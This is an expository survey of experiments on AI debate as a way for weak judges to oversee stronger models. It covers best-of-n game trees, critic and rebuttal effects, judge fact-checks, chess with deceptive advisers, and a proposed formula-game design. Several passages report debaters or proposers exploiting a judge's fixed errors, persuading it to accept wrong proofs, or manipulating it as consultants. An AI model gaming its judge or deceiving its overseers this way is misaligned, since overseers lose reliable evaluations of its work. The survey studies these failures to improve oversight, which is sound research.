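Ordinary language lets players argue about evidence they have not shown. Irving and colleagues built a game in which two people argue over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal one pixel. Alice can say that a certain spot is the cat's green eye. If Bob knows the spot is another colour, he can win by revealing it, so leaving it hidden effectively concedes the colour. Irving and colleagues found in informal play that lying was extremely difficult once the players knew the game,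 but they left formal experiments to later work.

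## Language-model and chess debates with more rounds or more options

In a debate in ordinary language, players can consider only a sample of the possible statements, so their play is far from optimal. In 2026, Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies debate as a way to train AI systems, built small game trees from such samples. This let its researchers measure how the answers changed when they added rounds or gave each player more options.

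### A game tree built from samples

In the shortest version, a language model called the proposer answers a question and a weaker model judges the answer. The second version adds a critic, which has to argue that the answer is wrong, and the third adds a rebuttal from the proposer. The judge then decides whether the answer is correct, and the proposer's score is the probability the judge gives to "yes" rather than "no".

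| Version | Moves | What the researchers sampled | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | 1 | 50 solutions | 50 |
| Proposal and critique | 2 | 50 critiques of each solution | 2,500 |
| Proposal, critique and rebuttal | 3 | 20 rebuttals to each critique | 50,000 |

Training would make a model more likely to produce statements that win. The researchers imitated this with best-of-n selection, in which a player draws n statements from its pool, with repeats allowed, and keeps the one with the best score. A larger n stands in for stronger play. If the pool holds N statements ranked from 1 (worst) to N (best), the chance of selecting the one with rank r is

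```
(r/N)^n − ((r − 1)/N)^n
```

The first term is the chance that no draw ranks above r, and the second is the chance that every draw ranks below it. For a pool of 50, the formula gives these chances:

| Statements drawn (n) | Selects the best statement | Selects one of the best ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 20% |
| 10 | 18% | 89% |
| 20 | 33% | 99% |

Like the quantilisers in the image games, these players favour good moves without always choosing the best one. The best of 50 samples may also be much worse than the best possible statement.

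The researchers evaluated the tree from the bottom up, as in minimax:

1. For each critique, they averaged the judge's scores over the 20 rebuttals, giving more weight to the rebuttals that best-of-n would select for the proposer.
2. For each solution, they averaged these values over the 50 critiques, giving more weight to the critiques that hurt the proposer most.
3. They applied best-of-n to the 50 solutions, using the values from step 2 as scores.
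4. They added up the chances of selecting each correct solution, which gave the proposer's accuracy.

A stronger critic could improve the proposer's answers. For example, suppose there are two solutions, three critiques of each and no rebuttals.

| Solution | Judge's scores after the three critiques | Value with a random critique | Value with the better of two | Value with the best critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
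| A, wrong | 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| B, correct | 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.50 |

Only one critique exposes the flaw in A. If the critic picks a critique at random, A has the higher value and the proposer learns to prefer it. If the critic draws two critiques and keeps the more damaging one, B has the higher value.

Two teams had already used best-of-n debaters in 2024, but neither built the whole tree. According to Arcadia Alignment, Khan and colleagues put a placeholder in one player's turn, while Kenton and colleagues asked a language model to choose the most persuasive argument. Both used multiple-choice questions and measured the judge's accuracy rather than the proposer's.

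### More options for the proposer

The main experiments used 28 questions from three benchmarks: LiveCodeBench (programming problems), ARC-AGI-1 (puzzles about patterns in coloured grids) and miniF2F (mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step). A program can verify answers to all three, so the researchers knew which solutions were correct. The debaters were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the main judge was Qwen3.6-35B, a smaller model. The researchers chose questions that Sonnet got right in 5 to 60 per cent of eight attempts, to leave room for improvement.

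With no critic, increasing the proposer's n from 1 to 20 raised its accuracy on the ARC puzzles by about 20 percentage points. On LiveCodeBench, the judge accepted the proposer's programs more often, but fewer of them were correct. With 20 programs to choose from, the proposer is more likely to find one that exploits a fixed error in the judge. Extra options can therefore help or harm, depending on whether the judge gives its highest scores to correct answers.

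### Adding a critique and a rebuttal

Adding a critic reduced this overfitting to the judge on LiveCodeBench and the Lean proofs. The proposer won less often, but its answers were more accurate. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on LiveCodeBench and also raised it on the ARC puzzles. On the Lean proofs, the rebuttal lowered accuracy but raised the proposer's win rate, so the extra move helped the proposer persuade the judge to accept wrong proofs.

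Longer debates also contain more text, so the proposer might have done as well by thinking for longer. To test this, the researchers gave the proposer a thinking budget equal to the longest critique and rebuttal combined. Debate still did better on LiveCodeBench and ARC. On the Lean proofs, extra thinking did better, which suggests that finding a proof was more of an obstacle than choosing among those found.

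The control doesn't fully separate the effect of depth from the effect of the critic's help, because the critic is a much stronger model than the judge and each extra move gives the judge more of a stronger model's work. When the researchers let the judge reason at length before its verdict on LiveCodeBench, the proposer's accuracy without a critic rose, but the other results barely changed. They infer that the judge gained more from a stronger model's comments than from its own extra reasoning.

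The general pattern also held for other debaters and judges, and for a further set of 30 randomly chosen questions that Sonnet answered correctly in some but not all of 50 attempts. The researchers did not test how much the results depend on the debaters' instructions. They warn that their method treats each question separately, whereas a model in training might learn to mislead the judge in a way that works on many questions.

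### More options for the critic

Giving the critic more critiques to choose from had no clear effect on accuracy. In LiveCodeBench debates with rebuttals, a stronger critic seemed to help when the proposer was also strong, but the statistical uncertainty was too large to confirm this. Small benefits are hard to detect with this method because a weak critic barely changes the ranking of the solutions, and a strong one relies on a few critiques out of 50, which makes the results noisier.

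The comparison also gives the weaker critic an advantage. When n is 1, a solution's value is the average over all 50 critiques, so the proposer gets a fairly reliable score even from a critic that picks at random. A follow-up analysis found that this averaging accounted for most of the benefit. Selecting the most damaging critique added little, except in LiveCodeBench debates with rebuttals. Similarly, in the image games, averaging the judge's verdicts over random evidence often did about as well as a debate between perfect players.

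The overall average combines questions with different results. A stronger critic did help on five of the ten LiveCodeBench problems, mainly because it was more likely to produce a numerical counterexample. On one problem, even the strongest critic found no working counterexample, and selecting the most damaging critique made the proposer less accurate.

In one problem where it helped, a walker takes a random walk from the centre of a star-shaped tree with N arms, each M vertices long. The program has to calculate the expected number of steps before the walker has visited every vertex. The proposer guessed the formula N × M × (N × M + N − 1), which gives the correct answer of 20 for the sample case, N = 2 and M = 2.

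For N = 2 and M = 1, the formula gives 6 but the correct answer is 5. The walker reaches one end in a single step. It then returns to the centre and chooses an end at random until it picks the other one, which takes an average of two attempts of two steps each. A weak critique of this case also gave 6 and described the match with the formula as accidental. The judge gave the program a score of 0.59. A stronger critique gave 4, described the formula as wrong, and lowered the score to zero.

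Arcadia Alignment describes the stronger critique as a successful counterexample. The case does refute the formula, but both critiques give a miscalculated answer for it, and the judge reached the right verdict after reading a wrong number. Best-of-n selects critiques for their effect on the judge, so a false counterexample could likewise lead the judge to reject a correct program.

Because the tree was so large, the researchers saved money by having the critics write without reasoning first. A critic would often raise and abandon several false objections before finding a real flaw, and by then the judge was suspicious of everything it wrote. Both players' instructions also forbade them to concede, so a critic facing a correct solution had to invent an objection.

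### Debates that end after the first critique

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, tested debate with fewer rounds. The proposer answered a programming problem or a grid puzzle from ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to ARC-AGI-1. The critic could agree or disagree with the answer, and the two then exchanged rebuttals. In a shorter version, the judge saw only the answer and the critic's first message. In consultancy, the proposer defended its answer with no critic.

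The judges' scores are macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct answers and recognising wrong ones, so a judge who accepts everything scores badly even if most answers are correct. The table also shows how often judges did their own checking when they reached the right verdict.

| Debater and judge | Task | Debate's lead over consultancy (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, full debate | Judge checked, first critique only |
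|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Grids | 14.0 | 88% | 91% | 100% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Grids | 15.7 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% | 25% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% | 16% |

Debate helped in the first three pairings, but removing the rebuttals barely changed the scores there. The judge gave the same verdict with and without the rebuttals in 94 to 99 per cent of cases. In the last two pairings, judges checked about twice as often in full debates as after the first critique alone, but debate still did no better than consultancy.

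Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones and the judge tested the critic's claims. In one successful case, a program had to construct a tree with n vertices whose subtree sizes added up to s. The program rejected only totals below n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. The critic pointed this out, and the judge confirmed the error using n = 3 and s = 3, where the smallest possible total is 5. Without the critic, the judge had checked the supplied examples and accepted the program.

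In one failed case, the critic correctly warned that a program gave the wrong output for n = 0. The judge included n = 0 in a table of checks, but filled in the entry using a special rule that the program did not contain, then rejected the objection. Another round might have let the critic point out this mistake, but that would have helped only if the judge had read the code more carefully the second time.

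These results seem to conflict with Arcadia Alignment's finding that rebuttals helped on programming problems and grid puzzles, but the two experiments measured different things. Elasky and colleagues tested whether the judge labelled a given answer correctly, while Arcadia Alignment tested which answers a proposer would give after selecting for the judge's approval. A rebuttal may change few verdicts on ordinary answers and still matter when the proposer searches for unusual ones.

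The critic's role may also explain part of the difference. Arcadia Alignment's critic attacked every solution, so a correct one needed a defence. The other critic could agree with a correct answer, so there was less to rebut. Neither team tested this explanation. Elasky and colleagues say that rebuttals might still be useful in training, and that their results depend partly on the judge's instructions. A simpler prompt reduced debate's lead in the first Qwen pairing, but it remained statistically significant.

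### More checks by the judge

Another experiment in 2026 kept the debate at three rounds and varied how many facts the judge could check. Its 106 questions were about three invented worlds, whose descriptions the debaters could read but the judge could not. After the debate, the judge could ask a language model with access to the descriptions whether particular statements were true. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

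| Judge | No checks | 1 check | 2 checks | 5 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% |

A few checks made both judges less accurate. The larger judge often checked an honest statement that was broadly true but too strongly worded, received a "no", and turned against the honest debater. The smaller judge more often confirmed a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and then trusted the rest of that debater's argument. With 20 checks, the larger judge made no mistakes, but this test covered only 39 debates.

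Extra steps therefore help only if someone chooses them well. Here the judge chose them, rather than the optimal opponent assumed in the theorem, and the answers were sometimes misleading.

### Chess players with dishonest advisers

Researchers can also study weak judges in chess, where they can use programs to check which advice was good. In *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020) proposed training some chess advisers to help the player win and others to make the player lose, without telling the player which kind was giving the advice. They also suggested having a friendly and a deceptive adviser debate each move in front of the player.

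The proposal includes a case in which the number of options matters. A prize is behind one of N doors, the adviser knows which one, and the player can open only one door. If the player has no other information, following the adviser is better than guessing whenever the chance that the adviser is friendly exceeds 1/N. That threshold is 50 per cent with two doors and 1 per cent with 100. Chess differs because players can partly judge the moves for themselves, so a deceptive adviser has to recommend moves that look good.

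In 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, suggested a chess experiment in which a player would have three human advisers, two of whom would lie. *Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) describes the first game. The player, Alex, had an estimated US Chess Federation rating of 800 to 900, and the opponent was Komodo 12, a program that Zane put at 1200 to 1300. The advisers were rated at roughly 1500 to 1600. Zane advised honestly, while Adam Yedidia and a player called aphyer tried to make Alex lose. They discussed the moves online for about two and a half hours.

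Alex won. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 300 to 500 points below an opponent scores only 5 to 15 per cent on average, so the win is some evidence that the advice helped. But the ratings were rough estimates, and Komodo lost material through simple mistakes. The deceptive advisers had also planned to give mostly good advice at first and mislead Alex later, and the game was decided before aphyer had done much damage.

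The discussion did not reliably reveal who was honest. Alex thought aphyer was 70 per cent likely to be the honest adviser. At move 21, Zane recommended a queen move that would have been a serious mistake. Aphyer also thought it was the best move but argued against it to mislead Alex, which saved Alex from the blunder. Near the end, Zane recommended a good simplifying move that everyone else rejected because it looked suspicious. Zane considered the win mildly encouraging but doubted that it would carry over to a larger gap in skill.

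In the second game, the gap was larger. A beginner received advice from three players rated about 1900 on Chess.com and lost to a weaker version of Komodo. At move 22, the honest adviser called a tempting capture a horrible blunder, but the beginner was short of time and made it anyway. The advisers could rarely discuss more than one or two moves ahead because the beginner could not follow longer lines, so extra depth in the argument was of little use to this judge. The advisers relied instead on general principles, which a dishonest adviser could cite as easily as an honest one.

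There were only two games, both with the same format and number of advisers. The second game had a larger gap in skill than the first, but the beginner also misunderstood chess notation and thought there was only one liar.

A commenter on the first game objected that chess may be a poor test of debate because, given enough time, "the debaters can basically just play out the game." The judge would then only need to recognise checkmate, as the novice only needs to count the score in Go, and the debate would mostly test how well the advisers play. The commenter suggested asking about a single move on which strong players agree but weak players are unsure. Limiting the length of the discussion would force the player to estimate which side is right, and allowing longer discussions could show whether more depth improves that estimate.

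*AI debate*, an online exercise from November 2023, came close to this format. It showed amateurs an argument between a truthful and a deceptive chess AI about one position, and asked them to choose a move and say which AI was truthful. In a second position, readers could question both. A human author wrote all the arguments and replies, so the exercise did not test how programs would argue. No published experiment seems to have had chess or Go engines debate in front of a weak judge while varying the length of the debate or the number of moves under discussion.

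### The cost of longer debates

Exhaustive trees soon become too expensive for this kind of experiment. For each question, Arcadia Alignment's tree of 50 solutions, 2,500 critiques and 50,000 rebuttals required about 52,500 calls to the debater model, which cost around $500. Judging the transcripts added only about $3. The rebuttals made up 95 per cent of the calls, so the two-move version would have cost about $24 at the same price per call.

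| Change to the three-move tree | Calls per question | Cost at the same price per call |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52,550 | $500 |
| Twice as many options at every move | 410,100 | $3,900 |
| A fourth move with 20 options | 1,052,550 | $10,000 |

A ten-move tree with 20 options at each move would have about 10^13 leaves and cost around $100 billion, while a single ten-move debate would need only ten calls.

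Monte Carlo tree search would need fewer calls, but the branches it explores depend on each player's strength, so the researchers would have to build a new tree for each combination of strengths. With the full tree, they can calculate the results for any n from the same samples.

Cost is one reason these experiments provide little evidence about growth. Another is that none of them made the same kind of problem larger in regular steps. LiveCodeBench, ARC and miniF2F are collections of separate problems. Arcadia Alignment also selected questions by how often Sonnet answered them correctly, which measures how hard they are for one model but not how their difficulty grows with size. The chess games all used the standard board.

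The number of moves did not grow with the problems either. Arcadia Alignment's longest debates had three moves, whatever the question. In the idealised theory, three-move debates can solve problems up to at most the third level of the polynomial hierarchy, however well the debaters play. Comparing two moves with three on a fixed set of questions can show whether a rebuttal helps there, but it can't show how many moves larger questions would need.

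## What an experiment on game size can test

An experiment on game size can measure how far real players and judges fall short of the perfect play and exact judging that the PSPACE theorem assumes, and whether this does more harm in larger games. It can't confirm the theorem, because the theorem guarantees that the right side wins at every size when those conditions hold.

An experiment on game size requires a family of problems that grows in regular steps and has known answers. Hex is an obvious candidate, but a larger board gives the players both more turns and more options per turn. Formulas like those in the Formula Game let experimenters change the two separately. The design below is hypothetical, but it borrows methods from existing studies.

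### One formula, several trees

Suppose a formula has 24 variables. Alice and Bob each set 12 of them, and Alice wins if the finished formula is true. The tree has 2^24 leaves, or about 16.8 million. A program that checks a million leaves a second can check them all in 17 seconds, so it can solve 1,000 formulas in under five hours. With 40 variables, a single formula would take 13 days.

The players can set these variables in several ways without changing the number of leaves:

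| Variables set before the turn passes | Variables set per move | Options per move (b) | Moves (d) | Changes of turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 64 | 4 | 3 |
| 6 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 24 | 3 |
| 12 | 1 | 2 | 24 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 24 | 7 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 24 | 23 |

The first three rows trade branching for depth. In all three, Alice sets six variables and Bob sets six, then both do so again. Perfect players get the same result in all three, because consecutive moves by one player amount to one larger move. This holds even if the judge makes mistakes, as long as they are the same mistakes on the same leaves. Random players also do equally well on average in all three, since six coin tosses are equally likely to produce any of the 64 combinations. Any difference in accuracy must therefore come from players between these extremes, who may find good moves more easily in one format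 than in another.

Only the alternation changes in the last four rows. This can change the right answer, as it did in the Formula Game, so the experimenters have to solve each formula again for each pattern of turns.

They also have to choose the number of clauses, the bracketed conditions that must all be true. With too few clauses Alice nearly always wins, and with too many Bob does. *New Models for Generating Hard Random Boolean Formulas and Disjunctive Logic Programs* (2018) describes a region between these extremes where random formulas are hard, with easier ones on both sides. *QBF Solving by Counterexample-guided Expansion* (2016) cites evidence that quantified formulas are hardest when they are equally likely to be true or false. The number of clauses that gives this balance may differ between patterns of turns, so the experimenters should find it for each pattern. Otherwise, accuracy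 could change just because the formulas had become easier.

Alternation can also affect some players more than others. Lonsing and Egly (2017) found in *Evaluating QBF Solvers* that the performance of different kinds of formula-solving programs varied substantially with the number of alternations. An experiment on debate should therefore use more than one kind of player.

To test the effect of game size, the experimenters would increase the number of variables from 8 to 28 in steps of four. The players would switch turns after every variable, so the number of turns would also grow, as reaching PSPACE requires.

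### Players and judges with known faults

The first run should use an exact judge and have a solver play both sides. This checks the software, because the run should give the right answer every time. The experimenters can then change one condition at a time.

Experimenters would first replace the solver with programs that use limited search or have learned through self-play. Since the value of every position is known, they can count how often each program makes an error that gives away a win, and measure how much computation it needs to keep this error rate below a chosen level, such as 0.1 per cent. Training a new opponent against a fixed copy of each program would show whether its errors are predictable enough to exploit, as KataGo's were.

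They would then return to perfect players and give the judge a known error rate. They would create fresh errors by reversing 1 per cent of verdicts at random after the games end. This would lower the right side's win rate by at most one percentage point in every version. They would create fixed errors by choosing 1 per cent of leaves in advance and always reversing the verdict there.

The effect of fixed errors depends on how often the turn passes. Suppose all of Bob's options on his last turn should lose. If he sets six variables on that turn, he has 64 options, and the judge has a 47 per cent chance of misjudging at least one. If he sets 12, at least one misjudgement is almost certain. If he sets only one, the chance is 2 per cent, but small errors can then grow as they move up the tree through 23 changes of turn. The solver can calculate the total effect by applying minimax to the judge's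 faulty marks.

Random errors are unrealistic, so another test should use a judge who always overlooks the same clause. This judge gives Alice the win whenever that clause is the only false one, and never errs in Bob's favour. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites work by Voudouris and colleagues showing that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that a diverse jury may reduce the risk. Panels of judges who overlook different clauses could test this in the formula game.

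The last runs would combine limited players with a faulty judge. The combined harm may differ from the sum of the separate harms, because a weak player may fail to find the judge's mistakes.

### What the judge can do without a debate

Debate helps only if the judge does better with it than without it. The simplest comparison is direct judging, in which the judge gets the formula but no debaters. The judge should have the same computing limit in every condition, such as n² evaluations of a formula with n variables.

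On small formulas, the judge can solve the problem alone within this limit. With four variables, it can check all 16 leaves. With 16 variables there are 65,536 leaves, but if the judge tries the best moves first, it can prove who wins by checking 256, which is exactly its limit. With 24 variables, a proof may need 4,096 leaves, and the judge can check only 576. High accuracy on the smaller formulas would therefore be poor evidence for debate, and the useful comparisons begin at about 20 variables.

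Consultancy is harder to adapt. A consultant that sets all the variables can make almost any formula true or false, so it can win on either side and the judge learns nothing. Debate would easily beat this baseline. In a fairer version, the consultant plays one side and the judge tries up to n² random sequences of moves for the other. If only one of Bob's 4,096 possible sequences refutes Alice, 576 random attempts will find it 13 per cent of the time. The difference between this rate and a real opponent's measures how much the opponent's choice of moves adds.

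Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, make a related objection to earlier debate experiments. Many of these assigned the consultant a random side, so debate did better partly because its judges heard both sides, while the consultant's judges heard only the wrong side half the time. Letting the consultant choose its side creates a different problem. In their tests on school mathematics, Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the correct answer more than 90 per cent of the time, so a judge who believed everything it said would have been very accurate while providing no oversight.

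They propose measuring the debater's incentive instead, using the agent score difference, which is the score an AI system earns by arguing for the true answer minus the score it earns by arguing for the false one. If the judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 when the system argues for it, and the false answer 0.6 when the system argues for that, the difference with logarithmic scores is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. In the formula game, a consultant who sets every variable wins on either side, so the difference is zero.

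*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) adds a useful intermediate baseline, in which the judge sees the proposed answer but no argument for it. The critic's lead over this judge matched the pattern of where debate helped, but the judge's own ability to solve the problems did not. Five pairs of models are too few to establish a general rule.

### How to interpret the results

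| Result | What it would support | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy stays high as formulas grow | Players and judge are good enough at the sizes tested | Whether the judge could solve the formulas alone, or the larger ones are no harder |
| Accuracy falls with more moves, with turns passing at the same points | Slips add up faster than narrower choices prevent them | Slip rate per move and search budget |
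| Accuracy falls with more options, with turns passing at the same points | Players miss winning moves when they have many to consider | Share of moves that keep the win |
| Accuracy falls with more changes of turn | Judge errors grow as they pass up the tree, or players handle alternation badly | Repeat with perfect players, then with an exact judge |
| Accuracy stays high but the players' computation grows exponentially | Debate works here, but soon becomes too expensive | Other kinds of player, and sizes left out of the fit |

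Longer debates often give the judge more evidence, as in the six-pixel image game. Here, every version of a 24-variable formula gives the judge the same 24 values, so the amount of evidence stays the same when depth, branching or alternation changes. The judge still has more to read when the formula is larger, because it has more variables and clauses, so the experimenters should report how much the judge reads at each size.

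A fixed search budget can also distort the comparison, as it may have done in the image study. With 384 trial games for each turn that sets six variables, a player can try each of the 64 combinations six times or spend 64 trials on each variable. Neither division is clearly fairer, so the experimenters should test several budgets and look for results that hold across them. They should also count training, because Jones found in Hex that ten times as much training could replace about 15 times as much search during play. Two programs with equal search budgets may therefore have used very different amounts of total computation.

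Each program should play both Alice and Bob, on equal numbers of true and false formulas, so that differences in skill don't distort the results. The experimenters can then give one side four times as much search as the other and measure how much this changes the results.

Random variation can hide small effects. With 1,000 formulas, an accuracy of 90 per cent has a margin of error of about two percentage points. Using the same formulas for different move sizes makes the comparison more precise. If people act as judges, each should see only one debate, so that one debate can't influence the verdict on another. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used this design in its human experiment.

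### Oversight between models of different strength

Existing studies have measured parts of this design on different problems. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how the success of oversight depends on the strength of the overseer and of the system it oversees. They gave each language model two Elo ratings in each of four games, one as overseer and one as opponent. They then compared these ratings with a rough measure of the model's general ability, its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers.

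In one debate game, two models argued opposite answers over three rounds, and a third model judged without seeing the source text, if there was one. The experiment used 20 questions from each of four collections, covering common misconceptions, yes-or-no facts, long reading passages and logical deduction. On the misconception questions, models with higher general ratings did better as judges but about the same as debaters. The reading and logic questions gave similar results, but on the yes-or-no facts, performance in both roles stayed mostly flat as general ratings rose.

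Engels and colleagues also estimated how well a chain of overseers would work, with each trusted model checking a somewhat stronger one. For a total gap of 400 points in general ability, the estimated success rate was 51.7 per cent for debate and between 9.4 and 13.5 per cent for the other three games. The comparison overstates debate's advantage, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, whereas random players almost never win the other games. The estimates are also extrapolations, since the models' general ratings spanned only 274 points, from 1103 to 1377.

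The same study included a solved game in which players take turns adding one to four to a count, and the first to reach 21 wins. The winning strategy is to reach 1 and then every fifth number after it. Models wrote programs to play the game, and their ratings followed roughly the expected pattern, staying flat among the weakest models, rising with general ability, and levelling off once models found the strategy. Counting to 2,001 would make the game almost 100 times longer, but the same strategy would win. Perfect play at both lengths would therefore show very little about harder problems.

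### Two turns or four on school mathematics

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested their score difference on 100 school mathematics problems, each with one correct and one plausible wrong answer. Some debaters could use a calculator, but the judge, GPT-4o mini, could not. The scores below use a version of the measure where 2 is the best possible result and 0 means truth has no advantage.

| Protocol | Two turns | Four turns |
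|---|---|---|
| Debate, speaking in turn | 1.387 | 1.366 |
| Debate, speaking at the same time | 1.383 | 1.423 |
| Consultancy, judge starts | 0.367 | 0.283 |
| Consultancy, consultant starts | 0.348 | 0.327 |

A judge who saw only the problem and the two answers scored 1.235, so debate helped a little and consultancy hurt considerably. The researchers suspect the consultants manipulated the judge when answering its questions.

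Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found that doubling the number of turns had no significant effect on debate. They note that, in theory, more turns help only with problems higher in the polynomial hierarchy, and that their problems may have been too simple. They suggest repeating the test on harder mathematics. The formula game would test the effect of more turns more directly, because experimenters can choose how many changes of turn each problem requires.

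### Debates that are one round too short

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) analyses mathematically how the number of rounds affects accuracy. In its model, called feature debate, the answer depends on certain features of the world. Two perfect debaters take turns revealing one feature each, for N rounds, and can't lie about what they reveal. The judge updates its beliefs correctly on each feature but ignores that the debaters chose which ones to reveal.

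If the answer depends on at most N features, the debate reaches the right answer, because either debater can reveal all of them alone. If it depends on N + 1, the debate can fail completely. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of these features equal 1, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If one debater reveals only irrelevant features, the other can reveal only N of the relevant ones. The last feature, which one more round would have let that debater reveal, could make the total odd or even, so the judge stays at 50 per cent.

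For other questions, accuracy improves gradually with more rounds. In a second version of the model, each argument reveals one binary digit of a feature, and each feature matters at most half as much as the one before. The error after N rounds is then at most L/2^√N, with √N rounded down, where L limits how much the answer can vary. After 25 rounds, the error is at most L/32. The relationship between accuracy and depth therefore varies with the question, so an experiment that tests only one kind of formula could be misleading.

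A dishonest debater can also increase the number of rounds needed. Kovařík and Carey describe questions on which the dishonest debater can reveal an unlikely problem, and the honest debater must use a turn to reveal an equally unlikely solution. If each problem takes several turns to explain away, the debate may end before the honest debater returns to the main argument.

They propose repeating the debate with the speaking order reversed, a check that works without knowing the right answer. If the judge's final belief is 30 per cent in one order and 70 per cent in the other, at least one of these beliefs is wrong by 20 points or more. The check doesn't work for the formula game, where changing the order of turns changes the question.

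| Study | What it varied | What it left fixed or did not control |
|---|---|---|
| Jones | Size of the Hex board, players' computation | Exact rules for winning; depth and branching changed together |
| Engels and colleagues | Strength of judge and debaters | Three rounds, size of problems, rate and type of judge error |
| Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues | Two or four turns, speaking order, debater model, use of a calculator | One judge model, one set of problems |
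| Kovařík and Carey | Number of rounds compared with the number of relevant features | Perfect debaters, a judge who updates correctly |

None of these studies varied alternation separately from the number of moves or introduced judge errors at known rates. Kovařík and Carey left biased judges and unequal debaters to later work. They suggested modelling unequal debaters by running the same search program on both sides with different numbers of trial games.

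### Beyond the largest game tested

A finite experiment can't show what happens as the number of variables, n, grows without limit. Suppose the players' computation rises about fivefold between 20 and 30 variables. Growth proportional to n^4 and exponential growth of about 18 per cent per added variable both fit this. Between those sizes, the two curves never differ by more than 9 per cent, which an experiment could easily miss. At 100 variables, polynomial growth would require 625 times as much computation as at 20, and exponential growth about 430,000 times.

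Experimenters can reduce this uncertainty by fitting a curve to the smaller games and testing it on larger ones. Jones did this with Hex and found that the prediction error shrank rapidly as he added more small boards to the fit. But his largest board was 9 by 9, and the trend could change on larger ones. For example, a player using a stored table of answers could play perfectly at every size tested and fail at the next size up.

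Results on random formulas may also be a poor guide to other problems. *New Models for Generating Hard Random Boolean Formulas and Disjunctive Logic Programs* notes that programs designed to solve random formulas usually do badly on formulas from real applications, and vice versa. Debaters trained on one kind of formula could also do badly on the other.

The formula game also has an agreed ending, which debates about many ordinary questions lack. Kovařík and Carey point out that a computer can stop a debate after a fixed number of rounds, but someone has to judge when the debaters have nothing relevant left to say. If the question is whether to interview Eve, the experimenters have no solved value for checking the decision to stop or the final verdict.
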